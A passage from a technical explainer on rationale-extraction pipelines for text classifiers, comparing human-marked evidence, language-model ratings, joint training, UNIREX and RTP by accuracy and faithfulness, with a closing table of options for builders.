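On MultiRC, something else must also have gone wrong. Even if the three shortest rationale lengths had scored only 36, the 20% and 50% rationales would have averaged about 42, which is low given that half a passage should contain most of the evidence. Many of the predictors probably failed to train and gave the same answer every time, as happened to A2R, another pipeline in the same paper, which scored 36.4 with no variation between runs.

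A builder who has human-marked evidence can avoid both problems by giving the predictor whole sentences like the ones people marked, instead of cutting them down to a few words, and by checking how often the predictor gives each label. If the rationale has to be shorter than a sentence, a selector trained on the marked evidence could choose the sentence, and importance scores could then be used to choose words within it, though none of these studies tested that combination.

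### Comparing people, a language model and importance scores

Large language models can mark evidence without human annotation, but their choices vary in quality. In Yao and colleagues' tests, gpt-6-luna found most of the human-marked evidence on FEVER but only about half on MultiRC.

*Efficient Scientific Full Text Classification* (Brinner and Zarrieß, 2025) compares a language model's choices with other sources of supervision on the same task. Brinner and Zarrieß collected 436 scientific papers about invasive species. The classifier assigns the harm a species does to one of six categories. Five range from "minimal" to "massive", and the sixth is "data deficient". Experts had already classified the papers for the International Union for Conservation of Nature and quoted the sentences that supported their decisions.

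The selector was PubMedBERT, a BERT trained on biomedical text. For each sentence, it also received the species name and the three sentences on either side. Brinner and Zarrieß trained versions of it on four kinds of target:

- **Human evidence:** the sentences the experts had quoted.
- **Language model:** ratings by Llama-3.1-8B, which judged each sentence as not useful, slightly useful or highly useful.
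- **Entropy:** how confidently a full-text classifier assigned a category when it received only that sentence.
- **Importance:** how much a full-text classifier's output changed when they removed the sentence.

Each selector chose 15 sentences per paper. Brinner and Zarrieß trained a PubMedBERT predictor on these sentences and separately prompted Llama with them, without training it. The table gives macro F1.

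| Input | PubMedBERT, trained | Llama-3.1-8B, prompted |
|---|---|---|
| Full paper | 0.425 | 0.272 |
| Human evidence | 0.523 | 0.234 |
| Language model | 0.457 | 0.228 |
| Entropy | 0.453 | 0.322 |
| Importance | 0.442 | 0.403 |
| Random | 0.441 | 0.265 |

The trained predictor scored higher with every kind of selected evidence than with the full paper, and human-marked evidence gave the largest gain, almost 10 points. PubMedBERT had to process the full paper in pieces and average the results, and many pieces contained nothing relevant. This explains only part of the gap, because ModernBERT, which accepts up to 8,192 tokens at once, scored only 0.433 on full papers.

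The gain from the language model's ratings is much less certain. Llama's accuracies are all multiples of 1/59, so the test set evidently has 59 papers. Compared with using the full text, the selector trained on human evidence raised accuracy by the equivalent of about five papers, and the one trained on Llama's ratings raised it by less than one. Even the larger gain is only 9 percentage points, and an accuracy near 50% on 59 papers has a standard error of 6.5 points.

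The comparison also favours selection because the selectors were given the name of the relevant species and the full-text BERT models were not. Brinner and Zarrieß withheld the name to stop the classifier from learning which species are harmful. Some papers discuss several species, so some of the benefit of human evidence may come from removing sentences about the wrong ones.

Llama's ratings were consistent enough for the selector to imitate easily, but they differed from the experts' choices. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, the selector trained on Llama's ratings scored 0.91 against Llama's ratings of the test papers and 0.39 against the experts' evidence. On the latter measure, random selection scored 0.30 and the selector trained on the experts' evidence scored 0.54.

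The prompted Llama did worse with human evidence than with the full paper. Brinner and Zarrieß found that it rarely chose the lower-impact categories when given only that evidence. A list of 15 sentences about harm makes a species look dangerous, and Llama, unlike the trained predictor, couldn't learn from training examples that even papers about minor impacts produce such a list. A selector that works well for a trained predictor can therefore fail with a prompted one.

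Brinner and Zarrieß also drew ten different samples of 15 sentences from each paper and took a majority vote. With random sentences, this raised PubMedBERT's score to 0.496, close to the result with human evidence and no voting. But the prediction then depends on up to 150 sentences, and a faithful explanation would have to show all of them.

### Adding the missing context to a rationale

Selected sentences often refer to something outside the rationale. *Honest Students from Untrusted Teachers* (Eisenstein, Andor and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a passage about Eshmun, a young man from Beirut in Phoenician myth. The question is who revived him, and the answer is in the sentence "The grieving goddess revived Eshmun." Her name, Astarte, appears only in an earlier sentence, so a selector would have to include both sentences, however far apart they are.

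Their method, markup-and-mask, first adds the missing information in square brackets: "The grieving goddess [Astarte] revived Eshmun." The selector can then pass on this one sentence. To train the pipeline without human marks, Eisenstein and colleagues used PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, as a teacher:

1. PaLM rewrites each passage one sentence at a time, adding bracketed notes that explain pronouns and other references. The prompt contains five worked examples.
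2. PaLM reads the question and the annotated passage, quotes the most relevant sentence, and answers.
3. PaLM answers the question again from the quoted sentence alone.
4. A program compares both answers with the correct one and discards the example if either has a word-overlap F1 below 0.5.
5. A smaller model, mT5-XXL, trains on the remaining examples. It learns to write the notes without seeing the question, to select a rationale for the question, and to answer from the question and rationale alone.

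The third step removes quotations that seemed sufficient only because PaLM also had the rest of the passage. The smaller model writes its notes before it receives the question, so it can't tailor them to include the answer.

The table gives the F1 between predicted and correct answers on two question-answering data sets. QuoRef's questions are designed so that the reader must work out what pronouns and descriptions refer to.

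| Model | SQuAD | QuoRef |
|---|---|---|
| mT5-XXL with the full passage | 92.8 | 85.8 |
| mT5-XXL with notes and selection | 91.7 | 74.5 |
| mT5-XXL with selection only | 91.7 | 58.9 |
| PaLM with the full passage | 86.2 | 66.7 |

On SQuAD, the pipeline lost only 1.1 points with rationales about a fifth as long as the passage, and the notes made no difference. On QuoRef, the notes cut the drop from 26.9 points to 11.3, so much of the loss there came from removing context rather than from choosing the wrong sentence.

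Much of the remaining loss comes from questions that no single sentence can answer. One such question is in which country Rakoto Frah's troupe won a gold medal. The selected sentence mentions the medal but not the country, and adding a note with the location of every event would make the passage much longer.

The notes also weaken the faithfulness guarantee slightly. The predictor still receives only the rationale, but part of that rationale is now a model's description of text elsewhere in the passage. If a note names the wrong person, the user can't tell without checking the original. The smaller model was tested on a separate set of sentences that people had rewritten to stand alone. About two thirds of the words it added were correct, but it added only about a fifth of the words that people had added.

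The selector writes its rationale instead of choosing positions in the text, so it can alter the wording. About 8% of the rationales on QuoRef and 9% on SQuAD weren't exact extracts from the annotated passage. A builder can guarantee that the rationale comes from the text by rejecting any that fail an exact match.

A large predictor may also answer from what it learned in training rather than from the text. Eisenstein and colleagues tested this by replacing names in SQuAD passages and answers, for example "Winston Churchill" with "Patti Smith". All the models lost 3 to 4 points, including the one given the full passage. Some of that loss came from sentences that no longer made sense, so the models apparently relied mostly on the text.

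### Quotations from a model that has read everything

A simpler alternative is to give a language model the whole text and ask it to quote its evidence along with its answer. This avoids the accuracy drop, but the model can use text it doesn't quote.

PaLM worked this way in the second step of markup-and-mask. Eisenstein and colleagues used a separate model to test whether each quotation logically supported PaLM's answer. On QuoRef, the quotations supported 47% of PaLM's answers when the passages included notes and 36% when they didn't. The smaller model's rationales supported 64% of its answers. On SQuAD, the figures with notes were 76% for PaLM and 81% for the smaller model.

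These percentages measure plausibility, not faithfulness. The smaller model's predictor receives no text from the passage except the rationale, so the user can distrust an answer that the rationale doesn't support. PaLM receives the whole passage, so an answer that its quotation doesn't support may be based on text it didn't quote. Even a quotation that supports the answer may have played no part in producing it.

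Chan and colleagues trained a selector on human marks to highlight words, and paired it with a classifier that read the full text. On Movies, the classifier scored 95.8 and the highlights matched the human marks very closely. Yet the classifier barely needed the highlighted words: removing them lowered its confidence by an average of only 0.024, compared with 0.184 for words chosen by plain gradients.

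## When the cost is too high: joint training and full-input models

If better scorers, longer rationales and human-marked evidence still leave too large an accuracy drop, a builder can train the selector and predictor together, which keeps the faithfulness guarantee. Another option is to use a classifier that reads the whole text and train it to depend on the words it highlights. This recovers nearly all the lost accuracy but gives up the guarantee.

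### Joint training in the FRESH experiments

In 2020, Jain and colleagues mostly found that joint training loses more accuracy than training the selector and predictor separately, although it should lose less because the selector can learn which words help the predictor most. They compared FRESH, which trains the two separately, with Lei and colleagues' 2016 method and with HardKuma, which Bastings, Aziz and Titov published in 2019. Instead of using reinforcement learning, HardKuma makes a random on-off choice for each word in a way that lets gradients pass through. The table gives the mean macro F1 of each method's best variant, with the lowest and highest run in brackets.

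| Data set | Full-input model | Lei and colleagues | HardKuma | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.90 | 0.74 (0.47–0.84) | 0.60 (0.58–0.62) | 0.81 (0.80–0.82) |
| AG News | 0.94 | 0.92 (0.90–0.92) | 0.77 (0.18–0.78) | 0.91 (0.90–0.91) |
| Evidence Inference | 0.73 | 0.53 (0.45–0.56) | 0.50 (0.38–0.60) | 0.68 (0.59–0.73) |
| Movies | 0.95 | 0.87 (0.80–0.91) | – | 0.94 (0.93–0.95) |
| MultiRC | 0.68 | 0.64 (0.61–0.65) | 0.44 (0.30–0.55) | 0.67 (0.66–0.67) |

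The 2016 method beat FRESH by 0.01 on AG News and trailed it by 0.03 to 0.15 elsewhere. (HardKuma's 0.77 on AG News may be a median. If one of five runs scored 0.18 and none more than 0.78, the mean can't exceed 0.66.)

On SST, the 2016 method's best run scored higher than any FRESH run, and its worst did no better than guessing. Training it several times and keeping the run with the best development score might beat FRESH, but that takes far more compute. Jain and colleagues had already tried 20 combinations of the penalties for length and fragmentation on each data set, training for up to 20 passes through the data each time. FRESH has no such penalties and needs only two training runs, one for the support model and one for the predictor. HardKuma adjusts its penalties automatically, so Jain and colleagues kept the settings from the original code without running a search.

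The comparison probably understates what joint training can do. Jain and colleagues rebuilt both methods on BERT and trained only its top two layers. They warn that methods like HardKuma, which replace unselected tokens with zeros, may perform worse when the lower layers can't adapt. Both selectors also tended to keep the whole text or nothing, so Jain and colleagues cut the rationales to a fixed length at test time. The predictor then had to classify shorter rationales than it had trained on.

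Human-marked evidence helped the 2016 method considerably on Evidence Inference, more than it helped FRESH, but not on MultiRC.

### Why joint training gets stuck

Researchers call the main problem interlocking. Suppose the selector happens to pick "theater" from many film reviews early in training. The predictor learns whatever it can from "theater". If the selector then switches to "waste", the error may rise, because the predictor hasn't learned what "waste" indicates. The selector therefore keeps picking "theater", and the predictor adapts to it further.

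In *Interlocking-free Selective Rationalization Through Genetic-based Learning*, Ruggeri and Signorelli (2024) trace interlocking to the all-or-nothing selection of words. The predictor changes a little at every training step, but the selection stays the same until some word's score crosses the threshold. Meanwhile, the predictor can overfit to a poor selection.

Their method, GenSPP, looks for the selector with the shortest and least fragmented rationales that still allow accurate prediction:

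minimize Ω(selector), subject to *L*(best predictor for that selector) ≤ *l* + *ε*

Here Ω measures length and fragmentation, *L* is the predictor's error, *l* is the error of a full-input model, and *ε* is the increase in error that the builder will accept. Gradients can't solve this problem directly, so GenSPP uses a genetic algorithm:

1. Create a population of selectors with random parameters.
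2. Train a new predictor for each selector while keeping the selector fixed.
3. Score each pair on classification and rationale quality.
4. Combine the parameters of high-scoring selectors, change some at random, and train a new predictor for each new selector.
5. Keep the best selectors and repeat from step 4.

With *I* selectors and *G* generations, this takes *I* + *G* · *I*/2 predictors, or 1,040 for 40 selectors and 50 generations. In Ruggeri and Signorelli's tests on artificial data and hate speech, the method produced better rationales than competing methods, with similar classification performance.

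Two objections to FRESH are that it depends on importance scores from outside the pipeline and that nothing the predictor learns can improve the selector. The second is a real limitation. If the predictor would do better with "thin but" than with "acting shines", FRESH can't use that result to change what the selector picks. But without this feedback, training also doesn't reward label leakage, where the selector encodes the label in its choice of words. GenSPP does reward it, because a newly trained predictor can learn a selector's code, which gives that selector a high score.

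### Joint methods in 2025

Brinner and Zarrieß (2025) directly compare several joint methods with a full-input model in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*. They used BERT for film reviews and PubMedBERT for INAS, a set of 954 titles and abstracts from invasion biology. The INAS classifier has to identify which of ten hypotheses a paper addresses.

The two-player method in the table is a version of Lei and colleagues' design. The three-player method adds a classifier trained to predict the label from the *unselected* words, and trains the selector to make that classifier fail. A2R adds a predictor during training that reads the whole text with some words weighted more than others. The last row adds random noise to A2R's rationales. The scores are F1.

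| Method | Film reviews | Drop | INAS | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-input model | 0.965 | – | 0.776 | – |
| Two-player | 0.930 | 0.035 | 0.753 | 0.023 |
| Three-player | 0.955 | 0.010 | 0.703 | 0.073 |
| A2R | 0.955 | 0.010 | 0.654 | 0.122 |
| A2R with noise | 0.950 | 0.015 | 0.618 | 0.158 |

On film reviews, the best joint methods lost about as little accuracy as FRESH did in earlier studies. On INAS, the oldest design lost the least, and the refinements meant to improve training did worse. The size of these drops is uncertain because the film-review test set has only about 200 reviews and, as Brinner and Zarrieß note, results on INAS vary a lot between training runs. They also selected model versions partly by how well their rationales matched human annotations, which may have lowered accuracy somewhat.

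A2R's results depend heavily on the implementation. It lost 1 point on film reviews here but 15.5 points when Chan and colleagues ran it on BigBird in 2022. They also tested FRESH, which beat A2R by 14 points on Movies, 20 on e-SNLI, 28 on MultiRC and 3 on CoS-E. On SST, A2R was 0.6 points ahead, with a standard deviation of almost 12.

Other recent work focuses on how well rationales match human marks. Yuan, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* that joint training produces worse rationales with BERT than with older recurrent networks. On reviews of beer aroma, the token F1 between the 2016 method's rationales and the human marks was 41.8 with a small recurrent network and 32.0 with BERT. In nearly 48% of the test reviews, the BERT predictor was right even though the selector had selected at most a fifth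 of the marked words and at least 30% of its selection was punctuation or words like "the" and "of". Yuan and colleagues attribute this to BERT's last layers, which make the vectors for different tokens so similar that the selector can't easily distinguish evidence from filler.

They therefore use BERT's first seven layers as the selector and the remaining five as the predictor. Anyone who copies this design has to give the predictor the selected words themselves. Passing on the vectors from layer seven would break the faithfulness guarantee, because they already contain information from unselected words.

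In *Breaking Free from MMI*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025) address a different weakness. Once a rationale contains about 60% of the words that people marked, adding the rest barely improves the prediction, so training does little to make the selector include them. They instead train the selector to maximize the length of the vector that the predictor computes from the rationale, because familiar and informative input tends to produce longer vectors. With BERT and rationales containing 10% of each review, accuracy rose from 91.5% with the 2016 method to 93.5% for beer appearance, and from 84.0% to 91.0% for aroma.

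Neither of these two papers gives a full-input score in its main results, so the accuracy drop is unknown. Yuan and colleagues report accuracies of both 98.2% and 85.6% for their own method on beer appearance, at nearly the same rationale length, apparently because their two comparisons follow the setups of different earlier studies. None of the three 2025 papers uses a separately trained pipeline as a baseline, so the direct comparisons with FRESH date from 2020 and 2022. In both, joint training did at best about as well as FRESH.

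On FEVER and MultiRC, Paranjape and colleagues' jointly trained model, given human-marked evidence for a quarter of the texts, beat a separately trained pipeline given such evidence for all of them.

### Training a full-input model to depend on its highlights

A classifier that reads everything may barely use the words that a separate model highlights, as Chan and colleagues found on film reviews. Their method, UNIREX, adds terms to the training loss to change this:

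loss = *L*_task + *α*_c · *L*_comp + *α*_s · *L*_suff + *α*_p · *L*_plaus

*L*_task is the usual classification error on the full text, and the weights *α* set how much the other terms count. Let CE(·) be the classifier's error on an input, computed as minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gives the correct label. With *x* for the full text, *r* for the highlighted words and *m* for a margin, the next two terms are

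*L*_suff = max(−*m*, CE(*r*) − CE(*x*)) + *m*

*L*_comp = max(−*m*, CE(*x*) − CE(*x* without *r*)) + *m*

*L*_suff is large when the classifier does worse with the highlighted words alone than with the full text. *L*_comp is large when the classifier still does well after those words are removed. *L*_plaus penalizes the highlighter for giving low scores to words that people marked.

Suppose the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 with the full text, 0.80 with the highlighted words alone and 0.60 without them. The three errors are 0.05, 0.22 and 0.51. With a margin of 0.1, *L*_suff is 0.27, so training will push the classifier to do better on the highlighted words. *L*_comp is zero because removing the words increases the error by more than the margin. Without a margin, the classifier could keep lowering its loss by getting worse at the remaining text.

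Chan and colleagues average both terms over several rationale lengths. With five lengths, the classifier must process eleven versions of each training text: the full text, five sets of highlighted words and five remainders. However, the method needs few human-marked texts. On SST, the highlights still matched people's choices well when people had marked only 0.5% of the training sentences (about 35).

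Picking the top-scoring words is an all-or-nothing step, so gradients from *L*_suff and *L*_comp can't reach the highlighter through it. They instead train the classifier to rely more on the words the highlighter picks. In the dual version of UNIREX, the highlighter is a separate model that learns only from human marks. In the shared version, the highlighter and classifier use the same language model, so all the loss terms affect both.

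The next table compares the two versions with an ordinary classifier whose input words are highlighted using plain gradients. The sufficiency gap is the average fall in the probability of the predicted label when the classifier receives only the highlighted words. It is zero for any select-then-predict pipeline because the predictor never receives anything else. The averages cover rationales containing 1% to 50% of the text.

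| Data set | Score, ordinary | Score, dual | Score, shared | Gap, ordinary | Gap, dual | Gap, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 93.8 | 93.8 | 93.7 | 0.256 | 0.167 | 0.113 |
| Movies | 95.3 | 94.3 | 94.8 | 0.107 | 0.216 | 0.213 |
| MultiRC | 69.8 | 67.5 | 69.2 | 0.120 | 0.165 | 0.171 |
| e-SNLI | 90.8 | 90.5 | 90.6 | 0.380 | 0.346 | 0.356 |
| CoS-E | 63.6 | 62.5 | 62.1 | 0.352 | 0.321 | 0.424 |

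UNIREX lost at most 2.3 points, while FRESH lost 15 points on SST and 39 on CoS-E in the same study. UNIREX's faithfulness results are less convincing. The shared version more than halved the gap in confidence between the whole passage and the highlighted words on SST, but on Movies and MultiRC the gap was larger than with plain gradients. This may be because these versions highlight the words people would mark, and the classifier has to learn to rely on them. A third version uses integrated gradients to choose the highlights and needs no human marks. It scored 93.0 on SST with a gap of 0.171. Its gap on MultiRC was −0.071, which means the classifier was more confident with the highlighted words than with the whole passage.

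High accuracy on familiar texts also doesn't guarantee high accuracy on other texts. Chan and colleagues trained on SST and tested on Yelp and Amazon reviews without retraining. The ordinary classifier got 92.5% right on Yelp and 91.1% on Amazon, the dual version 92.4% and 89.4%, and the shared version 86.6% and 81.8%. The dual version is the safer of the two if the texts may change.

Brinner and Zarrieß's method, RTP, trains the classifier on full texts as usual. A single model outputs a label and, for each class, a score between 0 and 1 for every token. RTP then creates two altered texts, one with the unimportant tokens faded towards a blank and the other with the important tokens faded. It feeds both back into the model and adjusts the token scores until the first text yields the correct label and the second doesn't. Because RTP never trains the classifier to do better on the altered texts,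 the highlights have to fit the classifier. UNIREX, by contrast, partly adjusts the classifier to suit the highlights.

RTP scored 0.975 on film reviews and 0.777 on INAS, slightly above the ordinary full-input model on both. Brinner and Zarrieß attribute these gains to chance. The sufficiency gap was −0.029 on film reviews and 0.088 on INAS, though Brinner and Zarrieß averaged over different lengths than Chan and colleagues did and used the probability of the correct label. Training takes longer because it adds an extra pass through the model and because learning the highlights requires more passes over the data.

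### What a full-input model can't guarantee

With UNIREX or RTP, the prediction may depend on text that isn't highlighted. Two reviews with the same highlighted words can get different labels, which can't happen in a pipeline with a fixed predictor.

A sufficiency gap of zero doesn't rule this out. A classifier might give the review with "what a waste of time" a 0.99 probability of being negative, and give the same probability to those five words alone. With the full review, it may still have relied on the remark about leaving the theatre. High comprehensiveness makes that less likely, since it means the prediction weakens without the highlighted words, but the classifier may have needed them only in combination with others. Both measures are also averages over a test set, so they are weak evidence about any single decision.

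### The case against pipelines

Chan and colleagues argue that pipelines perform worse than ordinary classifiers because they hide most of the text from the predictor and are hard to train end to end. They add that a pipeline can guarantee that the rationale is sufficient for the predictor's decision, but not that it is comprehensive, since the discarded text may contain just as much evidence.

A defender of pipelines can answer that FRESH avoids end-to-end training and that its accuracy drop depends on the task and the scorer. In Chan and colleagues' own study, FRESH scored 94.0 on Movies, while UNIREX with integrated gradients scored 93.3. In Chrysostomou and Aletras's experiments, FRESH with scaled attention and a fixed rationale length lost only 2.4 points on SST.

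A rationale that omits relevant evidence is still a complete account of what the predictor used, because evidence the predictor never received can't have influenced its choice of label. It isn't a complete summary of the text, though, and this matters more when a user wants all the evidence on both sides, for example in a report on a suspected overdose.

Chan and colleagues' ranking also gives the guarantee little weight. Their composite score averages faithfulness, plausibility and task performance, and faithfulness is the average of sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Sufficiency, the one measure on which pipelines are perfect by design, therefore counts for a sixth of the total. UNIREX's average lead of 32.9% over the strongest baselines depends on these weights, and someone who must be able to prove what a classifier read would give the guarantee more weight.

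Their user study shows one practical benefit of a pipeline, though the example comes from a poor one. Five people used a model's highlights to guess its predictions on 50 SST sentences. For A2R trained with human marks, they guessed only 41% correctly, because the model often highlighted sensible words and then predicted the opposite sentiment. For example, it answered "positive" given a rationale close to "bad … ridiculous". A user can tell that this answer is wrong because the predictor saw only the rationale. With a full-input model, the user would have to consider whether another part of the sentence justified the answer.

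### Sending uncertain texts elsewhere

A builder could also use the pipeline only where it is reliable and send the remaining texts to a full-input model or a person. None of the studies discussed here tested this combination, so its benefits are hypothetical. If the pipeline keeps a share *c* of the texts, the overall accuracy is

accuracy = *c* · *A*_kept + (1 − *c*) · *A*_sent

where *A*_kept is the pipeline's accuracy on the texts it keeps and *A*_sent is the accuracy of the full-input model or person on the others. Take an invented set of 1,000 texts on which the pipeline alone gets 880 right and a full-input model gets 930. The pipeline is confident about 800 texts and gets 760 of them right. The full-input model gets 164 of the other 200 right. The total is 924, so the accuracy drop shrinks from 5 points to 0.6, and 80% of the decisions keep the guarantee. The display must tell the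 user which decisions those are.

The simplest rule is to send a text to the full-input model when the predictor's confidence is below a threshold chosen on development data. This rule uses only the rationale, so the faithfulness guarantee also covers the decision to keep a text. But it fails when the predictor is confidently wrong. The pipeline that Chrysostomou and Aletras moved from Yelp to SST was badly overconfident, so a threshold chosen on Yelp would have kept many wrong answers. A predictor can also be confident because the selector gave it only one side of the evidence.

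Running the full-input model on every text and sending disagreements to a person would catch more of these errors. It takes more compute, and whether an answer is shown then depends on the whole text, although each label the pipeline assigns still depends only on its rationale. Under either rule, the builder should regularly measure both accuracies on recent texts.

### Choosing between the options

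The guarantee is most useful when the text is long. For a single sentence, the builder can use a full-input model and show the user the whole sentence, since that is all the text the model used. The table is a starting point for builders who have already measured the accuracy drop on their actual task.

| Task | Typical text | If the guarantee is essential | If it isn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of reviews | Hundreds of words | Separately trained pipeline with scaled attention; expect to lose 1 to 3 points | The same pipeline, or a full-input model with trained highlights if those points matter |
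| News topics | About 30 words | Separately trained pipeline with scattered words; expect to lose 2 to 3 points | Full-input model |
| Sentiment of a sentence, inference between two sentences, everyday-knowledge questions | One or two sentences | Full-input model, with the entire text shown as the explanation | Full-input model, with highlights only as hints |
| Questions about a passage | About 300 words | Pipeline that selects whole sentences and keeps the question visible; try joint training if some texts have human marks, and send uncertain cases to a person | Full-input model with trained highlights |
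| Questions about a full article | Thousands of words | Separately trained pipeline that searches the article sentence by sentence | The same pipeline, unless a full-input model that can read the whole article does better |
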